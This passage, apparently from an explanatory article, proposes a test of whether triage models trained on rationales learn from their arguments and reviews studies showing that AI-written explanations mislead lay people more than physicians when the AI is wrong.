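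Researchers could test this by training two triage students, one on coherent rationales and the other on the same rationales with their words shuffled, with the label before the rationale in both cases. They could then test both students on ordinary notes and on notes edited to deny or reverse the key findings. If the two did equally well on the ordinary notes but the student trained on coherent rationales did better on the edited ones, that student would have learned something from the argument and not just from its vocabulary. Wadhwa and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test questions, where this difference might not appear.

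### How explanations affect their readers

A convincing rationale can do harm even if it doesn't affect the classifier's label, because people may trust the label more after reading it. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, August 4, 2026), Orson Xu and colleagues measured this with language-model explanations of skin conditions. Nearly 800 people took part, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

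Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which lay participants decided whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care physicians had the harder task of listing the likely diagnoses for a skin condition. Participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with support such as similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

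DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these are percentage points, an AI with explanations would have to be right about 61% of the time to avoid lowering lay accuracy overall.

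The explanations also made lay participants more confident in wrong answers. Zewe reports that these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which is a concern when student models pick up stock phrases such as "ensure appropriate treatment".

Physicians were much harder to mislead, and their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Written explanations didn't clearly help the physicians. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with an explanation and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence more closely matched whether they were right.

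Other studies have found that explanations help doctors. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, lists an April 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with help from a language model. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning improved their results by 7.2% compared with showing its output without an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, but 20 did worse.

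These studies used different tasks and different forms of explanation, so their results don't conflict directly. Together they suggest that explanations can help people who know enough to check them, and are riskier for people who don't. For example, an experienced triage nurse might notice that a rationale doesn't mention a patient's breathing, while a caller using the same classifier at home might not.

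Experience didn't fully protect physicians from deferring to the AI. Columbia DBMI reports that they deferred more when they saw its advice before making their own judgement, especially when the advice came with a written explanation. A triage service could reduce this risk by having nurses record their own decision before seeing the classifier's label and rationale.
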